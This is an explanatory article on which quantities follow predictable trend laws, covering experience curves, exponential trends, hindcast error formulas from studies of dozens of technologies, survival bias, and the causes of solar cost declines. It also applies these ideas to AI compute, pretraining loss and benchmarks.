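# Which AI quantities follow predictable trends and which do not

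## What does it mean for a quantity to follow a trend law?

A trend law is a formula that forecasts a quantity from its own past course, or from the past course of one driver such as production. The most famous example is Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow about 40% a year. In 1936, Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls in a regular way as manufacturers build more of them. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found similar but slower trends in beer production and offshore gas pipelines.

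Some quantities in artificial intelligence (AI) behave like this, and others do not. Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, programs that acquire their abilities by learning to predict text. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo forecast that the largest training run of 2024 would take around 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) counts this among the forecasts that held up. Such a forecast requires little more than extending a straight line on the right sort of chart. Forecasting what the models would be able to do was much harder. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a chart of how well its successive models predict text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of that chart (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI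 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Olah and Clark (2022) described an unusual combination in these models, whose average error in predicting text falls predictably while their specific abilities and outputs are unpredictable. Anthropic, the AI company where they did this work, restated the point in a memo, which said that overall performance follows a trend in training resources but nobody can predict individual abilities.

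### The two formulas

The experience curve, or Wright's law, ties the cost of a unit to the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

cost = A × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Here A is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how steeply cost falls. Every doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by the same factor, 2^(−w). If w = 0.32, this factor is about 0.80, so cost falls about 20% per doubling. A product that costs $100 at 1,000 cumulative units costs $80 at 2,000, $64 at 4,000 and about $51 at 8,000. The formula does not include time, so the predicted cost would not change if the factories stood idle for ten years. Economists often interpret the law as learning by doing, with cumulative production as a stand-in for the effort people have put into the product.

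The exponential trend, which is the general form of Moore's law, ties cost to time alone:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

A trend law for a falling cost can be written as cost = Be^(−mt), where B is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since, e is about 2.718 and m is the rate of decline. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, which corresponds to an m of about 0.105. For a quantity that grows, such as the number of transistors on a chip, the minus sign becomes a plus. As Nagy and colleagues point out, the formula taken literally makes progress inexorable, because it depends on the date and not on anything a company or government can control.

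The two laws differ a great deal as explanations, but they usually give nearly the same forecast. Devendra Sahal observed that if cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, replacing time with production in the second formula turns it into the first, with w = m/g. For example, if cost falls 10% a year (m = 0.105) and cumulative production grows 39% a year (g = 0.33), production doubles about every 2.1 years and cost falls 20% in that time, which is the experience curve with w = 0.32 again. Nagy and colleagues checked this on 62 technologies. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured w was close to m/g. Consistent with this, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

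The laws make different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. If g in the example jumped from 0.33 to 0.66, the experience curve would predict that cost falls about 19% a year, while the exponential trend would still predict 10%. Past data from a period of steady growth cannot show which law is right, because both predict the same costs there.

### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

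Neither formula gives a straight line on ordinary graph paper. Farmer and Lafond put the price of a watt of solar capacity at about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. On an ordinary axis that fits the 1956 price, the later decades would look flat, and a reader could not tell whether the price had halved or stayed the same.

A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios, so that the step from $1 to $10 is as long as the step from $10 to $100. Taking logarithms of the exponential trend gives

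ln(cost) = ln(B) − m × t

which is a straight line against time with slope −m. The experience curve becomes ln(cost) = ln(A) − w × ln(cumulative production), a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. This is why a ruler is any use at all. Nardo credits the best AI forecasters' success on technical questions largely to their taking such charts seriously, even where the extended line led somewhere that sounded like science fiction.

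The slope of the line, m, also gives a doubling time (or a halving time, if the quantity is falling) of ln(2)/m, or about 0.693/m years. The price of solar modules, falling 10% a year, halves about every 6.6 years. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.916, so the quarterly additions double about every 0.693/0.916 = 0.76 years, or nine months.

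Doubling times also help in judging forecast errors. If a quantity doubles every nine months, a forecast that is too low by a factor of two is nine months behind. For solar modules, an error of the same factor amounts to more than six years. Large errors can look small on a chart with a logarithmic axis. If each factor of ten takes up one centimetre, a point three millimetres off the trend line is off by a factor of two.

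### When a trend counts as predictable

A quantity is predictable, in the sense that matters for planning, when forecasts made before the outcome have errors of known and tolerable size and are more accurate than some simple alternative. A close fit to past data is not enough, because a flexible enough formula will pass close to nearly all the existing points.

One way to check this without waiting for new data is a hindcast. The researcher picks a past date, fits the formula only to data from before it, and compares the resulting forecasts with what happened afterwards. Nagy and colleagues ran this test on six formulas. One of them, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, combined the experience curve and the exponential trend. It fitted past data well but produced large and inconsistent errors on the later data, so they dropped it from the comparison. Statisticians call this over-fitting,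 which can happen because a formula with more adjustable numbers can match chance variations in past data that do not recur.

The error needs a known size because a planner can do little with a single figure for 2030 without knowing whether it might be out by 10% or by a factor of ten. Farmer and Lafond forecast a spread of outcomes. Using data up to 2013 and experience with 53 technologies, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is last year's plus a fixed average change and a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year is not made up later, as it would be if cost always returned to a fixed line. Errors therefore grow with the distance of the forecast even if the average rate is exactly right, and any claim that a quantity is predictable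 needs to state how far ahead.

Coal shows most clearly why a fitted trend should be compared with a simple alternative. Over 150 years, its inflation-adjusted price has moved up and down by a factor of about three with no long-run trend, and Farmer and Lafond note that the record is consistent with a random walk without drift. Forecasting that the price will stay the same is therefore as good as using a fitted trend. Forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States did worse, and for several decades they were too low by roughly a factor of three. Errors that all fall on one side are a sign that the method is wrong. One example from AI is a set of figures that the writer Benjamin Todd published in March 2025 for what continuing existing trends would imply for AI capabilities by the end of 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he judged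 that the progress he had projected was too slow.

### From money to skills

The quantities people try to forecast in AI form a chain. Money buys chips, which supply compute, or calculation. Compute and better methods lower a model's error in predicting text. Lower error and further training raise test scores, which relate loosely to skills and useful work.

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and is the unit for counting compute. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to improve its output. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that has the model attempt tasks and strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method.

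Spending and training compute are linked by arithmetic. Training compute is the amount spent on chips, times the operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys (its price-performance), times the seconds for which the chips run. Suppose spending doubles in a year, price-performance improves by 40% and the running time stays the same. Compute then grows 2 × 1.4 = 2.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale the two growth rates add, so a sudden change in either one also changes the growth rate of compute. The same chips also carry out inference, so cheaper chips and better methods lower the price of both training and using a model.

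Developers first use compute for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. They measure success by pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which is an average penalty on text the model has not seen. The penalty is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the word that actually came next. OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The post describes most of modern AI as ways of harnessing what pretraining produces, though from afar it looks like a collection of techniques for separate skills. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate loss to compute, data and model size. These formulas do not include the date, so loss can fall steadily for years and then change pace when developers' budgets or methods change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining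 loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight segments to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. Extrapolating the earlier trend in January would have missed the steeper fall.

Test scores depend on both pretraining loss and the training that follows. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. It doesn't account for the later reinforcement learning that teaches the model to write code, solve science problems and act as a helpful assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability,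 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly argues that because loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later training and the move to models that reason at length before they answer. Mowshowitz also warns that loss figures from different model families may not be comparable, since developers use different data and split text into tokens differently.

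The last link, from scores to useful work, is the loosest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI models can complete with 80% success against figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the two companies. The benchmark-based lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on how well models and tasks are matched across quite different sources, but gaps this large would be hard to explain by mismatches alone.

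### Chosen, improved and discovered

People can control some of these quantities more directly than others. The boards and investors of a small number of companies decide how much to spend, and although spending may rise smoothly for years, one decision can end the trend without any technical obstacle. Price-performance and algorithmic efficiency (how much less compute a better method needs for the same result) improve through engineering, and nobody can schedule a particular improvement for a particular date. Still, Farmer and Lafond found that long-run technology trends tend to be consistent, even though each technology has its own causes for year-to-year ups and downs. Training compute depends on both spending and engineering, so forecasting it also means forecasting how much investors will spend.

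Developers design a model's training procedure, but they find out what skills it has by testing it afterwards. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these abilities as "discovered, not designed". OpenAI's own numbers show how little a model's loss helps to predict when a skill will appear. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the company put the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

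Ganguli and colleagues argue that predictable overall performance and the appearance of useful abilities together drive the rapid development of large generative models. A company can invest in a larger model with some confidence about its loss, but it learns which skills the model has only after training it.

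## How well have trend laws forecast other technologies?

Researchers have tested trend laws on dozens of technologies, most unrelated to computing, by using earlier data to predict later data that was already known. The results show roughly how far off such forecasts tend to be after one, ten or twenty years, which provides a baseline for judging forecasts about AI.

### Six formulas and 62 technologies

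Nagy and colleagues collected yearly records for 62 technologies, which they sorted into chemicals, hardware, energy and other. The records span 10 to 39 years. They used every record they could find in research articles, government reports and market studies that covered both price (or cost) and production, had no missing years, and tracked a product whose unit kept the same function over the period.

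Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on these records. Two were the experience curve and the exponential trend. A third, which Goddard proposed in 1982, predicts cost from the current year's production alone. Goddard's theory was that progress comes purely from economies of scale, so a large factory makes each unit more cheaply than a small one, however much experience its owners have. The other three were an experience curve with a one-year lag, a formula by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen that uses both annual and cumulative production, and the Nordhaus combination, which Nagy's team dropped for over-fitting.

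For each technology, they ran hindcasts from successive starting years, each time forecasting the cost in every later year on record. They measured error as the difference between the logarithms of the actual and forecast costs. A forecast of twice the actual cost therefore counts as exactly as bad as a forecast of half the actual cost, and errors can be compared across products as different as beer and transistors.

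Forecast errors get larger and more scattered as the horizon lengthens, which makes them awkward to average. After trying many transformations, Nagy and colleagues chose the square root of the logarithmic error because it grows in a nearly straight line with the horizon. It starts at a fairly large value and rises by about 0.025 for each year of horizon. They report this as 2.5% per year, but it is a fixed yearly addition, not a compound rate. The logarithmic error is the square of this quantity, so it grows faster than in proportion to time.

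Suppose, for illustration, that the root error starts at 0.2 and the logarithms are base 10. Squaring 0.2 gives a log error of 0.04, and 10^0.04 is about 1.10, so the forecast is initially off by about 10%. After eight years the root error is 0.4 and the forecast is off by about 45%. After twenty years the root error is 0.7 and the forecast is off by a factor of about three.

Nagy and colleagues also used this method to forecast future costs from solar data for 1977 to 2009. They projected that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error grows from a factor of two at eleven years to a factor of about five at twenty-one.

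The experience curve gave the best forecasts, with the exponential trend close behind. Goddard's formula did worse at short horizons, and the Sinclair formula and, to a lesser extent, the exponential trend did worse at long ones. The experience curve's advantage over the exponential trend was borderline significant at the 5% level. Because the experience curve, which uses cumulative production, beat Goddard's formula, which uses annual production, at short horizons, Nagy and colleagues infer that manufacturers learn from past output. They also think economies of scale matter, because Goddard's formula was not much worse.

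The gaps between technologies were about ten times as large as these gaps between formulas. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. A technology's history is therefore a better guide to how far to trust a forecast than the choice of formula.

The comparison also slightly favors the experience curve. Unlike the exponential trend, which needs only a date, the experience curve predicts cost from cumulative production. A hindcast uses the actual production figures, which a forecaster at the time would have had to guess.

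### Why the two best formulas nearly tie

Sahal's explanation for the tie takes one line of algebra. If cumulative production grows from a starting value Q₀ at rate g, so that it equals Q₀ × e^(gt), the experience curve becomes

cost = A × (Q₀ × e^(gt))^(−w) = (A × Q₀^(−w)) × e^(−wgt)

The part in brackets does not change over time, so it corresponds to B in the exponential trend, and the rate of decline is m = wg. With w again at 0.32, if production grows 40% a year (g = 0.336), then m = 0.108 and cost falls about 10% a year. Cost would fall only about 3% a year if production grew 10% a year.

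Real production does not grow this evenly. Factory closures and recessions can cut output sharply from one year to the next. The two laws still mostly agree in those years, because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out the bumps and leaves a series that adds little information beyond the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* approximates the size of this effect. If the yearly growth of production scatters around its average g by an amount s, the growth of cumulative production scatters by only s × √tanh(g/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which nearly equals its input when the input is small. With g = 0.1 and s = 0.1, the scatter shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 2. For magnesium, production growth scattered by 0.63 in logarithmic terms and cumulative growth by 0.21.

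Other studies found a clearer difference between the two laws but disagreed about which forecasts better. According to the 2017 paper, Alberth found in 2008 that the experience curve did vastly better than a time trend. Magee and colleagues found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, which they measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. The 62 records can't settle the disagreement, because production grew too steadily in nearly all of them. Nagy and colleagues suspect that the exponential trend would forecast less well than the experience curve over longer periods, since information technologies have improved at an accelerating rate.

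### A formula for the size of the error

Nagy and colleagues found large errors even at the start of a forecast, partly because of how they fitted the trends. They drew a line through all the past data and took the forecast from that line, even if the latest price was above or below it. Their projected solar price drops sharply in the first year only because recent prices had been above the trend.

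Farmer and Lafond start from the latest price instead. Write y for the logarithm of cost. Their random walk with drift is

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

where μ is the drift, negative for a falling price, and the shocks have a standard deviation of K, the volatility. To estimate the drift they average the last m yearly changes. In that sum every intermediate price appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the estimate depends only on the first and last prices in the window. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest y plus τ times the estimated drift.

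Two things can put this forecast wrong. The first is the run of future shocks. Each adds K² to the variance of the error, so τ years of them add τK². The second is that the forecaster does not know the true drift. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². The two sources are independent, so they add:

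variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the horizon equals the length of the history. At much shorter horizons, future shocks cause most of the error, and the typical error grows with the square root of time. At much longer horizons, the uncertain drift causes most of it, and the error grows in proportion to time.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They used six years of prices (m = 5 yearly changes) to forecast up to twenty years ahead, and repeated this from every possible starting year, which produced 6,391 forecasts. Errors vary widely with the technology and the forecast horizon τ, so they divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility K and by the square root of (τ + τ²/m). If the model is right, the scaled errors should follow the same distribution for every technology and horizon. The predicted distribution is Student's t,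 which has fatter tails than a normal distribution, because K is estimated from only a few years of data.

The errors did grow with the horizon as predicted, but they were too big. The average squared error was about twice what the formula allowed. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to shocks that are not independent: a year in which a price falls unusually fast tends to come before another such year. They add a number, θ, that carries part of each year's shock into the next, and the formula becomes

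variance of the error = K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (τ + τ²/m)]

With θ = 0, the model reduces to the simple version, and the collapsed errors clearly failed a test against the predicted distribution. With θ = 0.63, they passed, and the model reproduced the size of the errors at nearly every horizon from one to twenty years.

The value of 0.63 deserves some suspicion because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors. When they estimated θ from the individual price records and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, and that value also failed the test. The 0.63 may also make up for other faults in the model, such as assuming that drifts stay constant. Still, it is a single number fitted to more than 6,000 forecasts, and it was not guaranteed to work across twenty horizons.

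Farmer and Lafond varied the length of the history used for forecasting from four to sixteen yearly changes. Longer histories reduced the errors about as much as expected if each technology had a constant drift. If the drifts had changed a lot over time, the older data would have made the forecasts less accurate. At long horizons, though, progress was on average slightly slower than forecast. Up to eleven years ahead, this bias was too small to distinguish from chance, and beyond that the data quickly become sparse.

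The formula also gives the estimated 5% chance that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. The solar record has 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Over seventeen years, the central forecast is a fall of 1.7 in the logarithm of the price, to about 18% of the 2013 price. With θ = 0.63, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.03, so a price that does not fall is at least 1.65 standard deviations above the central forecast, which has a probability of about 5%. With independent shocks, the standard deviation would be 0.76 and the probability only about 1%.

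### What a short history costs

Suppose a price has fallen 30% a year with a volatility K of 0.15, and a forecaster uses ten yearly changes (m = 10) to predict the price five years ahead (τ = 5). The central forecast is 0.7^5, or 17% of today's price. The simple formula gives the log price a variance of K²(τ + τ²/m) = 0.0225 × 7.5 = 0.169, so the standard deviation is 0.41. Since e^0.41 is about 1.5, the range of one standard deviation either way runs from 11% to 25% of today's price, and it should contain about two outcomes in three.

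With only three yearly changes, the second term grows from 25/10 to 25/3 and the total from 7.5 to 13.3, so most of the variance comes from uncertainty about the drift. The standard deviation rises to 0.55 and the range widens to 10–29%.

The calculation gives a small penalty for discarding seven years of data because it assumes that the forecaster knows the volatility, K, exactly. Three yearly changes give a very poor estimate of it. If 0.15 is an estimate, Student's t distribution has to replace the normal curve. With ten changes, the range that should contain 95% of outcomes then runs from about 7% to 43% of today's price. With three, it runs from about 2% to 177%, so the forecaster cannot rule out a price rise. The expected squared error with three changes is infinite, and Farmer and Lafond used at least four in their own tests.

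A volatility of 0.15 is also low for a price that falls 30% a year. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that those that improved faster were also more volatile. Milk improved by about 2% a year with a volatility of 0.02. Transistors had a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24, and DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83. Their fitted line puts volatility (K) at about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement, which gives about 0.29 for a 30% yearly fall (0.357 in logarithms). They guess that either technology investment involves a trade-off between risk and return or fast progress amplifies fluctuations.

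The table shows how these adjustments affect the five-year forecast. The central figure is 17% in every case. Each range covers one standard deviation either side of it, with K treated as known.

| Volatility K | θ | Range with 10 past changes | Range with 3 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 11% to 25% | 10% to 29% |
| 0.15 | 0.63 | 10% to 29% | 9% to 33% |
| 0.29 | 0 | 8% to 37% | 6% to 49% |
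| 0.29 | 0.63 | 6% to 47% | 5% to 63% |

Many AI data series cover only a few years and change by more than 30% a year, so the bottom row is probably closer to their situation than the top one. A planner can still learn from the bottom right-hand cell that a substantial fall is likely, but would be unwise to base a budget on the 17% figure.

### Forecasting from production

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Farmer, Lafond and others) applies the same treatment to the experience curve. It relates each year's change in cost to that year's change in cumulative production, and lets the shocks accumulate as before. It covers 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing for lack of production figures and electric ranges because production had not grown.

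This version replaces the τ²/m in the simple error formula with the square of the total growth in cumulative production that the forecaster expects over the horizon, divided by the sum of the squared yearly growth rates in the past. When production grows at a constant rate, this ratio equals τ²/m, and the two laws have the same expected error.

The ratio matters more when production is about to speed up. Suppose cumulative production has grown at a rate of 0.3 for ten years and a forecaster expects 0.6 for the next five. The ratio is then (5 × 0.6)² / (10 × 0.3²) = 9/0.9 = 10. If growth stayed at 0.3, it would be 2.5. Forecasting much faster growth also extends the experience curve further beyond the data that support it, which raises the uncertainty. Uneven past growth lowers the uncertainty because it gives a better estimate of w, just as a doctor learns more about a drug from patients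 on different doses than from patients who all take the same one.

In hindcasts, the experience curve was only slightly more accurate than the exponential trend, even though it was given the true future production. Its advantage appeared mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to judge by. For solar modules, with 41 years of data, the two methods gave drifts of −0.1209 and −0.1213 a year.

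The same paper gives reason to distrust the popular rule of thumb that costs fall about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Early studies repeatedly found a rate near 20%, but the paper says this was almost surely because of the products people had studied. In the paper's own data, cost fell about 5% per doubling for wind turbines, 23% for solar modules and 44% for transistors, so using 20% for a new technology is a guess.

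They also stress that nobody has established that production causes the fall in cost. If it does, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, and the two laws stop being interchangeable. Buying more would not have that effect if lower prices simply attract more buyers.

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of work on these models by Lafond and his colleagues at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. It is more a synthesis and research agenda than a new test, so the error formulas above still rest on the earlier hindcasts. The review also covers the links between patents and the spread of technologies through the population. The work on how technologies spread supplies the production forecast that an experience curve needs to forecast cost.

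In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026), Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues assembled the growth records of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They found that use follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of actual use, even decades ahead and even when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level at the time of the forecast.

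When production follows an S-curve, Sahal's argument holds only on the steep early part. Once growth slows, the experience curve predicts a slower fall in cost than the exponential trend does. Farmer and Lafond had already noticed in 2015 that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

Forecasting when growth will level off is hard. Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), shows that the standard ways of fitting an S-curve underestimate the final level, and that this bias can persist even after 30% of the curve has been observed. Its forecast for solar power in 2050 has a middle estimate of about 85 petawatt-hours a year (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours), roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% range is 18 to 290, a factor of sixteen. Predictions that feed such a forecast into an experience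 curve have this uncertainty as well as the curve's own error.

INET Oxford plans to extend this research to AI, studying both how fast people adopt AI tools and how the tools improve.

### Which technologies get into the databases

These results all come from databases that contain mostly successful technologies. People keep long price records for products that survive, and write papers about experience curves for products whose costs fell. A technology abandoned after four years could not have entered the set of 62, which required a ten-year record of price and production with no gaps. If the missing technologies were harder to forecast, the published errors are too small.

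Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and deliberately dropped the 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, motor gasoline, corn and refined cane sugar. They explain that they were interested in technologies that improve, which is fair, but their test uses each technology's whole record, including years that a forecaster in the hindcast is not supposed to know about. The test could also exclude some of the most instructive cases. A price that fell for fifteen years and then rose for fifteen would have an average change near zero, and would fail the test because its trend had broken.

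The filter removes easy cases as well as hard ones. Refined cane sugar was among the easiest technologies to forecast in the work of Nagy and colleagues, but the filter removed it because its price was not clearly falling. The error formula does not require a falling price, since a product with no drift, such as coal, fits the same random walk.

Nagy and colleagues used all the data that met their conditions, and argue that biases across many independent records are more likely to be random than to push in one direction. This helps with measurement errors, but survival bias is not random, so adding more surviving technologies does not cancel it. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis 10,000 times, each time leaving out a random half of their technologies, and errors grew with the forecast horizon in the same pattern. So no small group of products is driving the result, though this check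 cannot test the effect of products that never entered the database.

Even after selection, several of Farmer and Lafond's records contain clear breaks in trend, and their reported totals include the errors from these breaks. They also think cleaner data would have made the forecasts look better. Their records mix prices with costs and do not adjust for quality, such as the enormous improvement in televisions over the period. This noise inflates the measured errors and so works against the selection effect, but nobody knows by how much.

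*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* is the most open of the three papers about the limits of its data. Its authors took their examples from the existing literature and knew of no representative database with suitable costs to use instead. They acknowledge that the dataset probably has a strong sample bias, which limits how far the results apply elsewhere. Much of the dataset consists of chemicals from a single 1972 Boston Consulting Group publication, and many of those records are short.

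Newer research on S-curves has a similar problem. Wagenvoort included only technologies with complete S-curves and removed data from periods when a technology was dying out. This is reasonable for studying how successful technologies spread, but a forecaster looking at a product that has reached 5% of its possible market does not know whether it will complete the curve.

Selection is therefore a reason to treat the error formula's estimate as a rough minimum, at least for a series chosen because it already formed a strikingly straight line. Selection matters less for a two-year forecast than for a fifteen-year one, since an established technology has less time to fail or change course.

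## Why do some technologies improve steadily, and what breaks the trend?

Economists usually attribute steady falls in cost to learning by doing, economies of scale and research. In learning by doing, workers and managers who repeat a task find quicker and less wasteful ways to do it. Economies of scale, the basis of Goddard's formula, arise because a large factory spreads the cost of its machinery and overheads over more units. Research improves the product or the process through experiments outside routine production. All three tend to grow as an industry grows, so a chart of cost against cumulative production cannot separate their effects. These three causes also do not explain why each doubling of cumulative production should cut cost by the same percentage.

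### Trial and error in a design with many parts

In 1986 the economist John Muth showed that random search can produce this pattern. Suppose the cost of a part can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each attempt draws a new cost uniformly at random, and the manufacturer adopts it only if it is lower than the current one. When the cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a success halves the cost on average. At 0.05, only one attempt in twenty succeeds. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, so cost falls by about half each time the total number of attempts doubles.

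Few real products improve that fast, partly because changing one part affects others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009; final version 2011) extended the idea to a design in which each part affects d parts, counting itself. Each attempt picks a part, draws new random costs for all d parts it affects, and keeps them only if their total is lower. With d = 3, the three new costs must add up to less than the current total, and the chance of that is proportional to the cube of the cost. Halving the cost therefore takes eight times as many attempts, so doubling the attempts cuts cost by only about 21%.

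In general, the exponent of the experience curve is

w = 1/(γ × d*)

where γ measures how rare cheap versions of a part are, and d*, the design complexity, equals d when every part affects the same number of others. If γ × d* is 5, cost falls only 13% per doubling. The total number of parts affects how long the curve takes to settle into this rate but not the rate itself.

When some parts have more connections than others, the part that is hardest to improve limits the whole design in the long run. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven parts, 50,000 times each. In one design, four parts tied for slowest to improve, and the total cost fell fairly smoothly because their fluctuations averaged out. In another, a single part improved more slowly than the rest and came to make up nearly all the cost. The total then stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly whenever that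 part improved.

The model greatly simplifies engineering. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that it and its predecessors leave out the exchange between science and technology, and McNerney and colleagues themselves note that an intelligent designer should do better than random search. They proposed comparing the complexity of real designs with those designs' cost records but did not do so. Two other assumptions matter more for forecasting. Costs in the model can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and manufacturers never adopt a change that makes the product more expensive. The model can therefore explain steady or jerky progress, but not a limit to improvement or a rising cost.

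### Where the fall in solar costs came from

In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) examined what drove the experience curve for solar modules, whose cost fell from $29.07 a watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They wrote the cost per watt as an equation in silicon, other materials, factory costs, wafer area, efficiency and yield (the share of output that is not faulty), then calculated how much each variable contributed to the fall.

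| What changed between 1980 and 2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 | Share of fall, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency rose from 8% to 15.2% | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Other materials became cheaper per unit of area | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Silicon price fell from $126 to $26 a kilogram | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Thinner wafers and less waste saved silicon | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Wafer area grew from 90 to 243 cm² | 11% | 16% | 11% |
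| Typical factory grew from 1 to 1,000 megawatts a year | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Yield rose from 75% to 95% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Remaining factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

No single change dominated the fall in solar costs, and Kavlak and colleagues suggest this may be why costs fell so steadily. This fits the trial-and-error model, but it is not independent support because McNerney and Trancik worked on both papers.

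They then assigned each change to a broader cause. Research, meaning improvements that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, accounted for 59% of the fall. Economies of scale accounted for 22%, and learning by doing, defined narrowly as small gains from repeated routine manufacturing, accounted for only 7%. The experience curve still fits because growing sales also paid for bigger factories and private research.

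These percentages are shares of the fall in dollars, and $25 of the $28 fall happened before 2001. Trend laws use logarithms, and on that scale about 40% of the fall happened from 2001 to 2012. Economies of scale mattered much more in those years, so the 22% understates how much they contributed to the steady trend.

The breakdown also depends on the cost equation. A 2006 study by Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001 to factory size, against 8% in the newer work, mainly because the two treat materials costs differently. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that the method overlooks chance meetings of people and events without which solar power would probably still be expensive. Dividing up the past fall in cost doesn't show that it was inevitable.

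### Does production cause costs to fall?

Because lower prices attract buyers, an experience curve could appear even if experience did nothing to cut costs. Testing for this requires a case where production changed for reasons other than price. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War, when battlefield needs largely determined what factories made. Output also surged and then dropped, which helps to separate the effect of cumulative production from that of time. Ford's output of the M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car continued to fall.

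Lafond and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in costs went with growing cumulative production, or experience, and how much with a steady time trend. The time trend accounted for 33% of the fall in 152 monthly records of labour per ship, aircraft or vehicle, 60% in the unit costs of more than 500 military products, and 54% in indices of contract prices. Experience accounted for most of the rest. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that the two contributed in "roughly similar proportions".

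The labour records give the firmest support for an effect of experience. When Lafond and colleagues let each series have its own time trend, the effect remained in the labour records but disappeared from the contract prices, although with wide margins of error. They had no monthly figures for research on each product, so some of the apparent effect of experience may come from research that grew along with production. The effect also varied greatly between products, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

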